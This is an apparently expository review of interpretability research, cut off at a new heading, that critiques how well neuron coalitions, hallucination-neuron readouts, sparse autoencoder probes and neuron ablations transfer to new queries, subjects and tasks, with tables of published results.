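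Craswell and colleagues state that the 2019 passage task uses the same collection of 8.8 million passages as MS MARCO. Its queries are also of the same kind as MS MARCO's. According to *Learning To Retrieve* (2020), they come from Bing's search logs, and MS MARCO likewise consists of real web searches. The test queries also have MS MARCO labels, which Craswell and colleagues compared with the new labels.

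TREC adds a small set of new queries with much better labels. NIST started with 200 queries, favoured those on which the competing systems did neither very well nor very badly, and kept 43. Its assessors graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant) and made 9,260 judgments, or about 215 per query. The MS MARCO training data usually mark one passage per query as relevant and none as irrelevant. This change of labels makes the test out of distribution in a limited sense, and it has some value. Craswell and colleagues argue that a ranker is not robust enough for real use if it succeeds only on labels distributed exactly like its training labels.

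However, the assessors' grades don't matter for the two word-counting tasks, because a program computes the targets from the text. For these tasks, only the queries and the way the candidate passages were chosen change.

Retrieval researchers define a new domain more strictly. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled 18 datasets for testing search models on unfamiliar material, including biomedical articles, financial questions, tweets and news. Most of the models they tested had been trained on MS MARCO, so they count that dataset as in-domain and leave it out of the main comparison. They also measured vocabulary overlap between the datasets and found rather little across domains.

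Thakur and colleagues conclude that performance on MS MARCO is a poor guide to performance elsewhere. TAS-B, a model that turns queries and passages into vectors and compares them, scored 0.41 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.23 for BM25. But on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 0.38, below BM25's 0.47. The reranker they tested generalised better, beating BM25 on 16 of the 18 datasets. The two exceptions ask for arguments, a task very different from MS MARCO's.

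The fine-tuned rerankers may therefore work reasonably well on biomedical questions too. But a model can perform well in a new domain while relying on different neurons, so good performance would not show that the coalitions transfer. By Thakur and colleagues' standard, the TREC results cover new queries within a familiar domain. Testing the word-counting tasks in a distant domain would have been easy, since CQTR and mean TF/L can be computed for any text without human labels.

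The experiments also don't support the claim if "across domains" loosely means "across tasks". Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each task and found separate coalitions in each. They do not report testing any coalition from one task on another. This would have been an obvious test to run, because the models for the three tasks start from the same base, so their neuron positions correspond. One could take a coalition from the CQTR version of LLaMA, ablate the same neurons in the relevance version, and see whether the ranking gets worse. The MNIST experiment does not test this either, because it was a new search in an unrelated network.

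Chowdhury and colleagues also report the three tests only on TREC, with no corresponding figures for unused MS MARCO queries, which makes it hard to judge even the transfer to new queries. The readout's R² on TREC was 0.45, but the published results don't show whether it was the same on unused MS MARCO queries or, for example, 0.90, which would mean that half of its predictive power was lost on TREC.

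It is also somewhat unclear which queries they used. The main text names the 2019 and 2020 editions of the track, but the descriptions of the datasets and reproduction materials mention only 2019.

### Errors too large for a ratio

In an appendix, Chowdhury and colleagues report how well the models learned the word-counting tasks. They took the 43 TREC queries from 2019, sampled ten passages for each, and measured the mean squared error before and after fine-tuning. They list these errors in a table beside the increase in error from ablating one PAS coalition.

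| | LLaMA | Mistral | Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQTR: error before fine-tuning | 3.88 | 36.92 | 1.84 |
| CQTR: error after fine-tuning | 0.52 | 10.94 | 0.05 |
| CQTR: increase from ablation | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Mean TF/L: error before fine-tuning | 5.06 | 38.32 | 2.24 |
| Mean TF/L: error after fine-tuning | 4.49 | 22.23 | 0.00 |
| Mean TF/L: increase from ablation | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Some of these errors are very large. CQTR lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give a mean squared error of at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, LLaMA's error is twice that limit and Mistral's is 44 times it. The same limit applies to mean TF/L, on which both models do even worse. Pythia's error of 0.05 on CQTR is below the limit, but whether it beats the best constant guess depends on how much the ratios vary. If their standard deviation were 0.22, Pythia would only match that guess.

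Chowdhury and colleagues do not comment on this. Several explanations are possible:

- **Too little training.** The appendix gives 0.3 epochs for these tasks, meaning that the models saw less than a third of the training data. An untrained scoring head can produce numbers far outside the range from 0 to 1, and fine-tuning may not have had time to correct them. This fits the pattern in the table, where the model with the largest error at the start also has the largest error at the end. The main text gives 3 epochs, however, so the coalitions may come from better-trained models than the ones in the appendix.
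- **Sums reported as averages.** If each error is a total over the ten passages for a query, LLaMA's average error on CQTR would be a reasonable 0.05. Mistral's would still be 1.09, more than four times the limit.
- **Another scale.** The targets could be percentages. But then Pythia, before any fine-tuning, would have guessed CQTR to within about 1.4 percentage points, which is not believable.

Too little training seems the most likely of these, though the evidence is indirect. It would not make the coalitions meaningless, because predictions that are all too high by 3 can still follow the ratio perfectly, and a coalition can still carry the information.

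It does undermine the ablation results for these two tasks. Mistral's error on CQTR is more than 200 times Pythia's, yet ablating a coalition adds almost the same amount to both. This nearly quadruples Pythia's error but raises Mistral's by only about 1%. An increase in squared error also doesn't show that a coalition carries any information about the passage. If Mistral's predictions were all about 3.3 too high, which would produce its error of 10.94, raising every prediction by a further 0.02 would add 0.13 to the error. For a model with no such bias, a uniform shift of 0.36 would have the same effect. Ablating a neuron group with a constant activation, like the one Yavuz found with capital cities, could therefore produce the same increase in error.

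### How much can one coalition matter?

The strongest ablation result comes from the relevance task, which doesn't have this problem because shifting all scores by the same amount leaves NDCG@10 unchanged. Ablating a PAS coalition lowered NDCG@10 by 0.14 in LLaMA, 0.16 in Mistral and 0.17 in Pythia, compared with at most 0.04 for a cluster and 0.02 for a random group.

The effect is also surprisingly large. Fine-tuning raised NDCG@10 by about 0.57, so resetting a single coalition would undo between a quarter and a third of that gain. A model has about 4,000 coalitions, roughly 500 in each of the eight fine-tuned layers, and about a fifth of them are pairs. It is hard to believe that resetting an average pair of neurons, in a layer of roughly 14,000, would lower the score this much.

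In the MNIST network, PAS coalitions had 8 members on average, or 3% of a layer, and ablating one reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. In the language models, coalitions have about 28 members on average, or 0.2% of a layer.

The most likely explanation is that the drops are averages over selected coalitions, perhaps the largest or the most influential. Chowdhury and colleagues do not say which coalitions they averaged over. If they selected them using MS MARCO, the test would still be fair, but its result would apply only to a few exceptional groups. Selecting them by their effect on the TREC queries would exaggerate the drops, because some coalitions would rank high partly by chance.

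The largest coalition in a layer has more than three times as many members as the largest k-means clusters. If the averages favour large coalitions, part of their advantage over clusters could come from resetting more neurons. Size alone probably cannot explain the result, because the random groups have the same distribution of sizes as the coalitions and their drops are close to zero. In the MNIST experiment, all methods produced groups of nearly equal size, and PAS coalitions still had the largest effect.

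The published text does not make clear whether the drops describe the model's final output. The formula uses the symbol ℓ, which Chowdhury and colleagues define in a footnote as the layer-local score. If the formula is taken literally, they ranked passages by a score from somewhere between layers 7 and 14 of a 32-layer model. The drops would then not reflect how later layers compensate for the ablation or use what the coalition computed. The researchers may have reused the symbol for the final score, and the comparison with the total gain of 0.57 assumes that they did.

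Even on the favourable reading, Chowdhury and colleagues go too far in calling the coalitions "functionally indispensable". After a drop of 0.14 to 0.17, the rerankers still have an NDCG@10 of about 0.6, above the 0.51 that BM25 achieved at TREC.

The 95% intervals reported for these drops are as narrow as ±0.006, but they cover only the variation between three random seeds. They leave out the variation between queries, which is what matters for transfer. If the drop had a standard deviation of 0.2 across queries, its average over 43 queries would have a margin of error of about ±0.06, ten times as wide. The difference between PAS coalitions and clusters would probably still be clear with that margin, but smaller differences, such as the one between LLaMA and Pythia, would not.

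### What does a coalition align with?

Each alignment score is a coalition's best match among many features. Taking the best match raises the score of any group, even one with no real connection to the features. But random groups put through the same procedure scored only 0.04 to 0.07, so this effect can't explain scores of 0.55 and above.

The contents of the list are a bigger concern. Chowdhury and colleagues took the features from a public collection for research on ranking. Their definitions and probing experiment show that this collection includes CQTR and mean TF/L, the targets on which they trained two of the three sets of models. If they used the full list, a coalition in a CQTR model could score highly just by following the number that the model had learned to output. The alignment test would then be a second test of prediction and would add little about whether a human can understand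 the group. They could have checked for this by removing the training target from the list, or by naming the feature that each coalition matched.

This objection doesn't apply to the relevance models, since relevance is not one of the word-counting features, and their PAS coalitions have the highest alignment, at 0.63 to 0.67. But a good reranker's score will correlate with BM25 and similar features, so a coalition that follows the model's overall score would align with those features even if it computed none of them.

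The most important detail for transfer is that the test chooses each coalition's best match on the TREC data. A coalition could therefore match query coverage on MS MARCO but BM25 on TREC and still score high on both. The test shows that coalitions follow some retrieval feature on the new queries, but not that a label assigned on MS MARCO still fits. In the BERT study, labels no longer fit when researchers moved a unit to another dataset.

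### What does the regression predict?

The readout test has the soundest design of the three, but its description omits whether the regression was predicting the model's own output or the correct answer. Only predicting the output would count as predicting the model's behaviour. Predicting the correct answer would show that the coalitions carry information about the text, even if the model didn't use it. The two targets may have been far apart for a model like Mistral, which had an error of 10.94 on a ratio.

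For relevance, the R² of 0.47 is weak evidence that the target was the model's score rather than the TREC grades. The MS MARCO labels only distinguish relevant passages from the rest, while the TREC grades run from 0 to 3. A regression trained to predict values between 0 and 1 would fall well short of grades of 2 and 3, so an R² of 0.47 against those grades would be difficult to reach. This reasoning fails if Chowdhury and colleagues rescaled the grades or reported a squared correlation, as they did in the alignment test.

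The comparison with clustering shows that coalitions make better inputs for a regression than clusters do, but not that grouping neurons is useful. Testing that would require a regression on individual neurons, for instance the same number of single neurons chosen on MS MARCO, and another on the whole layer. If 500 single neurons predicted as well as 500 coalitions, the coalitions would add nothing. If the whole layer gave an R² of 0.9, the coalitions would be discarding much of what the layer contains. Chowdhury and colleagues include neither baseline, although an appendix plots how well linear probes recover retrieval features from each layer of a related reranker, RankLLaMA-7b.

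The results for OCA suggest that part of the coalitions' advantage over clusters may come from correlation alone. OCA doesn't use the model's output and is probably close to plain correlation, yet it achieves about two thirds of the improvement that PAS makes over the better clustering method. For CQTR, for example, R² rises from 0.18 with hierarchical clustering to 0.34 with OCA and 0.43 with PAS. When neurons rise and fall together, their average preserves the shared signal, but when they don't, much of it cancels out. The k-means baseline for the language models used each neuron's mean activation, which may reveal little about which neurons vary together. A baseline that clustered neurons directly by correlation would show how much of the advantage comes from correlation.

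Chowdhury and colleagues averaged the prediction results over the three models, so we also cannot tell whether the readout worked equally well in each. Separate values would be especially useful for CQTR, which Pythia seems to have learned much better than Mistral.

### Limitations that the researchers acknowledge

Chowdhury and colleagues list two main limitations. Their pair scores depend on the layer-local score and on interactions between two neurons at a time, so they leave out attention and interactions among three or more neurons. Each neuron also belongs to exactly one coalition, although neurons in early layers often respond to several unrelated things. The researchers plan to allow overlapping coalitions, include attention heads and reduce the computation needed to estimate pair scores.

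The MNIST appendix seems to be a response to reviewers. It opens by stating that it addresses whether humans can interpret the coalitions and whether the method works beyond large language models. Neither the appendix nor the list of limitations discusses whether the TREC queries count as another domain, and the plans for future work do not include a test on other kinds of text.

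## Can the activity of a few neurons forecast behaviour on unfamiliar subjects?

Chowdhury and colleagues froze their ridge regression before applying it to TREC, but the new queries were web searches like the old ones. Several other teams have looked for small sets of neurons whose activity indicates a hallucination, which is a fluent but false answer. They selected the neurons on one subject, such as general trivia, and tested the frozen readouts on others, such as medicine, law or finance. The readouts kept much of their accuracy in two of these studies and lost most of it in a third. The difference seems to depend less on the subject of the questions than on whether their format also changed.

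### How sparse probing works

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes, or readouts, that use at most *k* neurons, a method they called sparse probing. They tested more than 100 properties of text in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With *k* set to 1, the method can find a neuron that is active almost only on French text.

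Trying every group of *k* neurons would take far too long. A faster method scores each neuron by how much its average activation differs between texts with and without the property, then keeps the top *k*. Gurnee and colleagues also used an exact search for small *k*. For larger *k*, they refitted the probe repeatedly, dropping the neurons with the smallest weights each time.

They warned that a probe's success depends on the data chosen to test it. One neuron seemed to detect the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly when they compared titles with random text. But titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and the rest came from section headings, which are rare in random text. A title detector based on this neuron would produce many false positives on a corpus full of headings.

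Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, applied sparse probing to hallucination. Their procedure has five steps:

1. **Collect clear cases.** They asked a model each question from TriviaQA, a set of general trivia, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly. GPT-4o marked the words that contained the answer itself.
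2. **Measure contributions.** For each neuron *j*, they divided the length of what the neuron wrote into the running sum by the length of the whole MLP block's output: $$c_j=\frac{\lVert a_j W_j\rVert}{\lVert h'\rVert}$$ A neuron with an activation of 3 and an output vector of length 0.5 writes a vector of length 1.5. If the block's output has length 30, the neuron's contribution is 0.05. They averaged this over the answer words, and separately over the other words.
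3. **Fit a regression with a penalty.** A logistic regression turns a weighted sum of contributions into the probability of a hallucination. It chooses the weights θ to minimise $$-\text{log-likelihood}+\lambda\sum_j|\theta_j|$$ The other words served as extra examples of "no hallucination", so that neurons active throughout a response would not qualify.
4. **Select the neurons.** The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero. Gao and colleagues called the neurons with positive weights H-neurons.
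5. **Freeze the regression and score it elsewhere.** They applied it to single answers from other datasets, with equal numbers of true and false answers.

The penalty in step 3 adds λ for every unit of weight, so a neuron that improves the fit by less than λ per unit keeps a weight of zero. This produces a short list, but the choice between similar neurons can be arbitrary. Suppose two neurons carry the same signal and the fit needs a total weight of 2. The penalty is 2λ whether one neuron has all the weight or each has a weight of 1, so which neuron stays depends on small quirks in the data. A squared penalty would be 4λ in the first case and 2λ in the second, so it would keep both neurons.

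*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search with a stricter labelling procedure. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron that the regression left out.

### From trivia to medicine

Gao and colleagues tested the frozen regression in six models. NQ-Open has general questions like TriviaQA's, BioASQ has biomedical ones, and NonExist has questions about invented things, such as a medicine with a made-up name. The table gives the percentage of answers that the regression classified correctly, where guessing would score 50. The figures in brackets are the results for an equal number of random neurons.

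| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78 (62) | 72 (56) | 76 (59) | 91 (81) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81 (61) | 71 (57) | 70 (53) | 87 (57) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 77 (62) | 71 (60) | 71 (56) | 72 (57) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84 (65) | 69 (59) | 72 (62) | 96 (58) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 (56) | 63 (53) | 66 (53) | 43 (51) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83 (68) | 67 (59) | 74 (67) | 97 (70) |

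The published proportions imply that Mistral-7B has about 160 H-neurons and Llama-3.1-8B about nine, out of some 459,000 neurons in each model. The average accuracy of predictions from H-neurons fell from 79% on TriviaQA to 71% on BioASQ, but accuracy with random neurons also fell, so the H-neurons' advantage shrank only from 16 points to 13.

Simply changing datasets seems to have lowered the regression's performance at least as much as moving to medicine did, so the change of subject may not be the main cause of the drop. In five of the six models, the regression did better on biomedical questions than on NQ-Open, which is much closer to TriviaQA in content.

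The NonExist results are harder to interpret. The only truthful response to a question about an invented medicine is to say that one doesn't know it, so separating true from false responses on this dataset means separating refusals from confident answers. That is probably easier than telling a right answer from a wrong one. Even random neurons reached 81% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the H-neurons scored 43%, worse than guessing, so there is at least one clear exception to the "strong generalization across diverse scenarios" that Gao and colleagues claim.

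### Six subjects and five formats

The main evidence against transfer comes from *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026). They trained a sparse readout on each of six datasets and tested each one on all six, in five models with three to eight billion parameters. The readouts typically selected more neurons than the smallest of Gao and colleagues' groups contained. For example, the trivia readout selected 71 neurons in Phi-3.5 and 131 in Nemotron-4B.

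They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen right one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the five models, with a row for each training dataset and a column for each test dataset.

| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
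| General | **0.86** | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Legal | 0.53 | **0.80** | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Financial | 0.53 | 0.60 | **0.81** | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Science | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.54 | **0.80** | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Moral | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.85** | 0.53 |
| Code | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 | **0.59** |

The readouts average 0.783 within a dataset and 0.563 across datasets. A useless readout scores 0.5, so measured from there, they lose 78% of their advantage across datasets. Vaddi and Vaddi describe the loss as about 28% of the readouts' discriminative power, which understates it because they measure from 0. Without the code dataset, where the readouts barely worked to begin with, the averages are 0.82 and 0.59, so that dataset doesn't explain the drop.

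Individual results are less certain than the averages. Some test sets were small, with only 26 moral questions for Llama-3.1-8B. The same model's within-dataset score for finance is 0.89 in the main results but 0.66 (95% interval 0.53 to 0.78) in the robustness check. Across all models and datasets, though, the robustness check averages 0.79, almost the same as the main results.

The gap is therefore real, but its cause is unclear because most changes of domain also change the task. The general questions ask for a free-form answer, while the legal and science questions are multiple choice, with five options for legal and four for science. The financial task is to classify a sentence's sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and the moral and code tasks are yes-or-no judgments. Vaddi and Vaddi count every wrong answer as a hallucination, including a misclassified financial sentence.

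The one clear exception, between law and science, fits this explanation. Readouts transferred fairly well between these subjects, with scores of 0.70 and 0.72 on average and 0.87 and 0.85 in Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that the two subjects rely on structured logical reasoning. But these are also the only two multiple-choice datasets, so the neurons may instead reflect how a model chooses between lettered options when it is unsure. Testing the same science questions in multiple-choice and free-form versions would help distinguish the two explanations.

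Some transferred readouts did much worse than guessing. In Nemotron-4B, the readout trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, meaning it usually gave right answers higher error scores than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that some neurons signal errors in one domain and correct answers in another. A simpler possibility is that the readout tracked whether the model answered "yes" or "no". If the model's mistakes were mostly "yes" on code and mostly "no" on moral questions, such a readout would tend to rank the moral answers in the wrong order. This is only a guess, but a readout that scored just 0.56 on its own dataset is unlikely to have found a strong error signal that reverses in another domain.

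### Keeping the format fixed

The results from Cavus and colleagues are a useful comparison because all three of their datasets consist of open-ended factual questions. Their readouts for Gemma 3 4B used four to nine neurons in the main experiments. The AUROC values from the transfer tests are below, again with training datasets in rows.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | **0.81** | 0.87 | 0.72 |
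| BioASQ | 0.63 | **0.97** | 0.65 |
| NQ-Open | 0.68 | 0.81 | **0.70** |

The readouts averaged 0.83 on the dataset they were trained on and 0.73 on other datasets, so they lost about 31% of their advantage over guessing, compared with 78% in Vaddi and Vaddi's study. The readout trained on trivia did better on the biomedical questions in BioASQ than on trivia, mainly because mistakes on BioASQ are easier to detect. A readout trained on BioASQ scored 0.97 there, 0.10 higher than the trivia readout. On NQ-Open, the trivia readout slightly outperformed the one trained on that dataset.

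Transfer also depended on which dataset the readout was trained on. The BioASQ readout was the best on its own dataset and the worst on the others. A plausible reason is that a narrow dataset lets the regression rely on neurons that track errors only in that subject, while varied trivia questions make this harder.

All three studies applied their regressions unchanged, so refitting doesn't explain any of these differences. The choice of baseline partly explains them. Gao and colleagues compared H-neurons with random neurons, so any lead on BioASQ counted as success. Vaddi and Vaddi compared each transferred readout with its performance on its original dataset, so any drop counted against transfer. The trivia readout's 0.87 on BioASQ would look good compared with random neurons, but incomplete next to the 0.97 of a readout trained for BioASQ.

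The studies also differ in how they labelled answers and measured neurons. Gao and colleagues trained on questions that the model got consistently right or wrong, which excludes most lucky guesses. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so some of the "correct" answers in Vaddi and Vaddi's data are probably guesses. Their formula for a neuron's contribution also doesn't divide by the block's total output. These differences could explain some of the gap, although Vaddi and Vaddi's readouts worked well enough within most datasets.

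### A good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC depends only on how a readout ranks the answers. A monitor also needs a threshold, and in Cavus and colleagues' results the threshold often failed on unfamiliar subjects even when the ranking remained good.

The readout trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.54. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong answers a detector flags and the share of right answers it lets through, so a detector that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. The BioASQ readout scored 0.50 on both other datasets, so it was useless for detecting wrong answers there. The trivia readout scored higher, with 0.78 on BioASQ and 0.65 on NQ-Open.

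A uniform shift in the scores can make a threshold unreliable without changing the ranking, just as it made the echo neuron's readout unreliable without changing its correlation. Engineers could reset the threshold using some labelled answers from the new subject. This refit would be small, but a universal detector was supposed to make such data unnecessary.

Gao and colleagues faced a similar problem when they applied classifiers trained on fine-tuned models to the corresponding base models. They expected activations to shift too much for a fixed threshold, so they reported only AUROC, which was well above 0.5 on all three datasets. H-neurons can therefore still be used to rank answers in a closely related model, but the experiment doesn't test a detector with a preset threshold.

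### Predicting harmful replies before they appear

Gao and colleagues' regression uses neuron activity recorded while the model produces its answer, so it can recognise a hallucination but does not forecast one from the question alone. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) describes a test that comes closer to forecasting. It involved training a classifier on 1,500 activations of "safety neurons", which the paper associates with a model's avoidance of harmful replies. The activations were recorded at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

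The training prompts came from BeaverTails, one of five collections of prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. On the other four, the classifier predicted whether the reply would be harmful with an average accuracy of 79.4%. When the researchers used it to reject prompts in advance, the remaining replies were safer on every collection. These results are encouraging for monitoring, but all five collections test the same behaviour with hostile prompts, so they don't show how often the classifier would raise a false alarm on ordinary medical or legal questions.

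*Truth Neurons* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader claim that certain neurons encode truthfulness regardless of subject. The evidence is that suppressing neurons found on the TruthfulQA benchmark also lowered performance on other benchmarks. This experiment suppressed the neurons rather than using their activity to make predictions, so it doesn't establish that a fixed classifier based on them would recognise false answers on a new subject.

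### Would reading the whole layer work better?

Whole-layer readouts also transfer poorly, so if a few neurons do, the regression discarding too much may not be the reason. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) predicted whether an answer was correct from all 3,584 entries of the running sum near the end of Qwen 2.5 7B. They trained one readout on each of seven datasets and tested it on the other six.

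Readouts transferred among TriviaQA, NQ and SimpleQA, which all contain general factual questions. They transferred poorly to and from the biomedical questions of BioASQ and two sets of mathematics problems. Readouts trained on a mixture of six datasets still did substantially worse on the seventh. Even the best combination of the six other readouts, fitted using the target dataset, did worse than a readout trained on the target from scratch, so reweighting what the other readouts had learned did not provide all the information needed.

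The failure on BioASQ seems to contradict the two studies in which trivia readouts worked on that dataset. Azizian and colleagues used a stricter baseline, judging transfer against a readout trained on the target dataset. Their version of TriviaQA also supplied a passage to read, which makes it less like answering from memory. And they recorded the running sum at the end of the answer, whereas Gao and colleagues averaged neuron contributions over the answer words. Any of these differences could matter, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

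### Do a few interpretable units help?

In principle, a few meaningful neurons might predict behaviour in a new domain better than a readout of the whole layer, which may pick up accidental features of the training data. But selecting only a few may also omit neurons that become important only in the new domain.

The best direct comparisons use sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained readouts in Gemma-2-9B and tested them on eight datasets with altered inputs. The alterations included translating the text into another language, changing the spelling of names, and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Readouts from a small set of features often did worse on the altered data than an ordinary logistic regression on the whole layer.

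For example, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations this fell to 0.64, because the feature was not active on the French phrase. The feature was meaningful and not an accident of the training data, but it was narrower than its label suggested. If the model has another feature for the French phrase, a search on English text has no basis for selecting it. Gurnee and colleagues had pointed out the same weakness in sparse probes of neurons, which can leave out important neurons that are redundant in the probe's training data.

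Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether removing irrelevant features would help. For each of three tasks, they took the eight strongest features and had the language model o1 rank them by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on the altered data by 0.02 for "living room" and 0.05 for a test of logical entailment. The third task evidently needed all eight features. Both gains are small compared with the drop from English to French.

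Other comparisons gave similar but less uniform results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that autoencoder features did worse than whole-layer readouts at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) examines whether a model can tell that a question is answerable. Whole-layer readouts did better than autoencoder features within a dataset, but across datasets the performance of both varied widely and neither was consistently better.

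Researchers disagree about what these results show. Sam Marks responded to the DeepMind findings by arguing that even a perfect set of features might not produce readouts that transfer better. He thinks the experiments test whether a classifier generalises better when it relies on few concepts, which there was never a strong reason to expect. He thinks a fairer test would let people choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. The o1 experiment comes close to that test, though with a language model in place of a person, and it produced only modest gains. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap is still evidence against the autoencoders, because it suggests that they failed to find the right concepts.

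Whole-layer readouts can also fail when a model represents more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so that concepts must share dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies known concepts in new combinations. In a toy example, the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3. Sparse autoencoders failed to recover the new combination even when the researchers trained them on the correct values. Sparse coding, which runs a new search on each input for a few concepts that explain it, succeeded. The paper also argues that linear readouts of the whole layer fail on such combinations, so reading more of the layer's activations does not always solve the problem.

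Little work has yet compared individual neurons with a whole-layer readout. The transfer tests on hallucination compare H-neurons with random neurons, with chance or with their own performance on the original dataset, but not with a whole-layer readout trained and tested on the same data. Azizian and colleagues found that a penalty which kept only a few entries did not reduce accuracy within a dataset, so a few entries can be enough there. The autoencoder results suggest that using so few is more likely to hurt than help on unfamiliar inputs.

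## Does intervening on the same neurons have the same effect on new questions and tasks?

Unlike the hallucination detectors, which only read neurons, an intervention changes them. It transfers if the same change has the same effect on new inputs. Researchers at Goodfire, an American interpretability company, tested an intervention on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They gave it a two-step riddle about *The Lion King*, and it answered "Scar", the film's villain. They then removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, which they had found by tracing which parts of the network contributed to the answer. According to Yavuz, the model now answered "Simba", the hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24, compared with 0.91 when they removed 18 random neurons from the same layers.

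The example illustrates a larger argument by Cammarata, that researchers can understand most neurons directly. He makes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay that he calls a working hypothesis. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary estimate that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job. If so, one might hope that a group of neurons has the same effect wherever the model needs that job done.

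Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also doubts that labels for single neurons can together give a complete picture. In an example from Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could serve a quite different purpose when another neuron is active too.

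The Lion King group shows that a neuron group's label may reveal little about the effect of intervening on it. If the 18 neurons held the model's information about the film, removing them should produce an answer from outside the film. The model's answer after the removal, "Simba", suggests instead that it completed the first step of the riddle and failed at the second. Yavuz notes that Goodfire's write-up does not explain how the researchers chose the group's size, how they removed the neurons, or the effect of removing only some of the 18.

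### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

Yavuz did not have enough memory to run Qwen3-32B, so the experiments use four models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and do not test Goodfire's own neurons. Each group has 12 neurons, and each neuron is either changed or left alone, which gives 2<sup>12</sup>, or 4,096, combinations, few enough to try them all.

The interventions act only at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz used zero, mean and resample ablation as well as patching, and computed the means on a separate set of prompts.

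To select the neurons, Yavuz began with a quick estimate of each neuron's effect on the answer margin *m*. If *a* is the neuron's activation and *a*<sub>source</sub> is its activation on the prompt that supplies the patch, the estimates are

$$\text{zeroing: } a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\qquad\qquad \text{patching: } (a-a_{\text{source}})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

The derivative is the rate at which the margin changes with the activation. Yavuz then changed single neurons and measured the actual effect, testing every neuron in two layers in the first study and the 300 most promising neurons in the second. Each group contains the six neurons with the strongest measured effects and the next six ranked by estimated effect.

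If a neuron's activation is 3 on every prompt and the answer depends on it, the zeroing formula can give the neuron a high score, but the patching formula always gives it 0.

### A group that transfers because it is constant

In the first study, which used capital-city questions, zeroing the 12 neurons cut the answer margin by 27%, and the group passed every usual check. Yavuz then zeroed the same neurons on ten new capital questions, and the margin fell by 24%, while zeroing random neurons again had almost no effect. On rephrasings of the original questions, the subsets kept nearly the same ranking by effect, with correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. Fresh searches on the new questions always found the same strongest neuron.

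But when Yavuz replaced the group's activations with those from other capital questions, the margin moved by at most about 1%, whether or not the other question's right answer had the same letter. This replacement, which Yavuz calls a content-matched control, keeps whatever the questions have in common and changes only what distinguishes them. These neurons therefore showed no sign of carrying information about either the particular capital or the letter of the right answer.

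A rough calculation, which assumes that the margin changes in proportion to the activations, shows why zeroing and replacement give such different results. Zeroing changes a typical neuron's activation by 2.53, the median size in the group. Replacing the activation with one from another capital question changes it by about 0.12 to 0.17, since activations typically differ from their averages by 0.12. That is 5–7% of the change from zeroing, so if zeroing reduces the margin by 27%, replacement should move it by one or two per cent at most. Some activations will rise and others fall, which reduces the total effect further.

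The same arithmetic explains the successful transfer. The activations are also near their usual values on the new questions, so setting them to zero removes nearly the same signal and does nearly the same damage, whichever question the model is answering. Successful transfer is therefore limited evidence about a group's role.

It is less obvious how a constant signal can help the model choose the right answer. The signal must work through later layers, perhaps by strengthening whichever answer the model has already found, though Yavuz does not propose this explanation. If it simply added to the score for "A", it would help on some questions and hurt on others, yet the strongest neuron stayed the strongest for all ten questions even when Yavuz swapped the options. The signal could also belong to the two-option format, in which case the group might stop mattering if the same questions had no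 options to choose from.

This possibility slightly weakens the ablation evidence for the hedonic-games coalitions. The drop in NDCG@10 means the coalitions don't merely shift every score equally. But they could still control the strength of signals in later layers, because weakening some of those signals could change the order of the passages. Chowdhury and colleagues compared their coalitions with random groups and clusters, which would not reveal this, but using activations from other passages could.

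### Turning Scar into Simba

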